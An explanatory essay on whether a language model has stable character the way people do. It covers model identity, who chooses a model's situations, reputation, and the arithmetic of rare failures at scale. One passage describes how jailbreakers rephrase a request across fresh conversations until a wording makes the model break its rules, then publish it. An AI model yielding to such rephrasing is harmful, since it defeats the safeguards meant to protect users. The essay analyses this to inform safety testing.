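Whether a model has a single life depends on what counts as the model. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses several candidates that the philosopher David Chalmers has proposed. One is the model itself, which does not change during a conversation but behaves very differently in different contexts. Another is the thread of one conversation, which can draw on its own earlier text, at least until the conversation gets too long, but usually has a short life. The hardware is a poor candidate, because several machines may process one conversation and one machine may process many at once. Some products also switch between models partway through a conversation.

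*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that trains models to use "I" for different things, such as their weights, a single instance or a set of goals, and tests whether this changes how they behave. If it does, developers will partly choose, through training, the kind of continuity a model acts on.

### Who chooses the situation

A third view is that the contrast is real but has more to do with circumstances than with memory. People choose many of their situations, live among others who remember what they did, and can lose their jobs or their freedom. Users, some of them hostile, choose most of a model's situations.

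Doris thinks that people would behave better if they stopped relying on character. Suppose a colleague with whom you have been flirting invites you to dinner while your spouse is away. Doris advises declining the invitation rather than trusting your fidelity, because that decision is much easier to control than what you do once you have been drinking.

If people often avoid temptation in this way, some of the consistency that psychologists measure in daily life may come from people's choice of surroundings. The consistency is still real, since someone who turns down the dinner is acting on a value. But it may not last when somebody else controls the situation, as Milgram did.

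Reputation also works differently for models. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), an essay on people who turn to chatbots for advice, argues that a model has no personal moral history. Observers can see patterns across many calls but cannot trace them to "this same individual", and the companies control the records. Anthropic points out that Claude is still in "an unusually repeated game", because it talks to so many people that a few dishonest answers could badly damage trust in it. Claude therefore has a reputation as a product, but Anthropic suffers the commercial penalty and can change Claude's behaviour only through later training or new restrictions.

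Hostile users can also exploit a model's lack of memory. In jailbreaking, a user looks for wording that gets a model to break its rules. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* notes that rephrasing a rule can make a system treat it as a different one. If an attempt fails, the user can open a new conversation and try another wording on a model with no record of the first. Milgram would have had a similar advantage if he could have erased a defiant participant's memory each evening and tried a new script the next morning. D.B. would have been vulnerable too, since he might have kept his character but failed to recognise a swindler who had visited the day before. Memory therefore matters to the contrast mainly because it protects against people who keep trying.

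People usually have more control over their situations than models do, but the difference is one of degree. Prisoners and soldiers have little choice of situation, and confidence tricksters arrange situations for their victims. Companies can restrict what their models do and watch for repeated attacks, and Anthropic lets Claude decline a task openly, as a "transparent conscientious objector". Control over situations is still the most defensible basis for the contrast, because it does not require people to have unusually firm values. But nobody has measured how much of people's everyday consistency would remain if strangers, some of them malicious, chose their situations.

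### One failure in a thousand

A respondent that meets a great many situations can have an excellent average and still be unsafe. If the chance of failure in each encounter is p, and the encounters are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n encounters is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 0.1% chance of failure and 1,000 encounters, this is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Chance of failure per encounter | 100 encounters | 1,000 encounters | 1 million encounters |
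|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% | Almost certain |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | Almost certain |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% | Over 99.9% |

The calculation applies to people as well. If each of a bank's 1,000 cashiers has one opportunity to steal and a 0.1% chance of taking it, the bank has a 63% chance of at least one theft. Predicting what a particular cashier will do is harder, because two banks can have the same average rate of theft but different kinds of cashiers. In one, every cashier has a 0.1% chance of stealing at each opportunity, so any one of them has a 63% chance of stealing at least once in 1,000 opportunities. In the other, one cashier in 1,000 always steals and the rest never do, so a randomly chosen cashier has only a 0.1% chance of ever stealing.

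Most people also face few serious temptations, partly because they avoid them, whereas a popular model may have millions of conversations. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a million conversations would produce about 1,000 failures.

A model's failures are also unlikely to be independent, because every copy has the same weights. Suppose that one wording in a thousand always makes the model break a rule and the others never do. Ordinary users who each choose a wording at random would see a failure rate of 0.1%. A hostile user who found the wording could use it every time and publish it, and the failure rate among people who copied it would be close to 100%. But a developer could fix the weakness in every copy at once, which a bank can't do with its cashiers.

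A low failure rate in a safety test may therefore be a poor guide to how a model behaves after release, because users bring situations that the test didn't sample. Trhlik and colleagues similarly conclude from their experiment that safety results from one kind of task give limited assurance about another.

How much this matters depends on how much harm one failure can do. Average quality is the right measure for a chatbot that suggests recipes, but the chance of even one failure matters more for one that can transfer money or delete a hospital's records. Banks handle the same problem in people by requiring a second signature for large payouts, so that they do not have to rely on every cashier always being honest.
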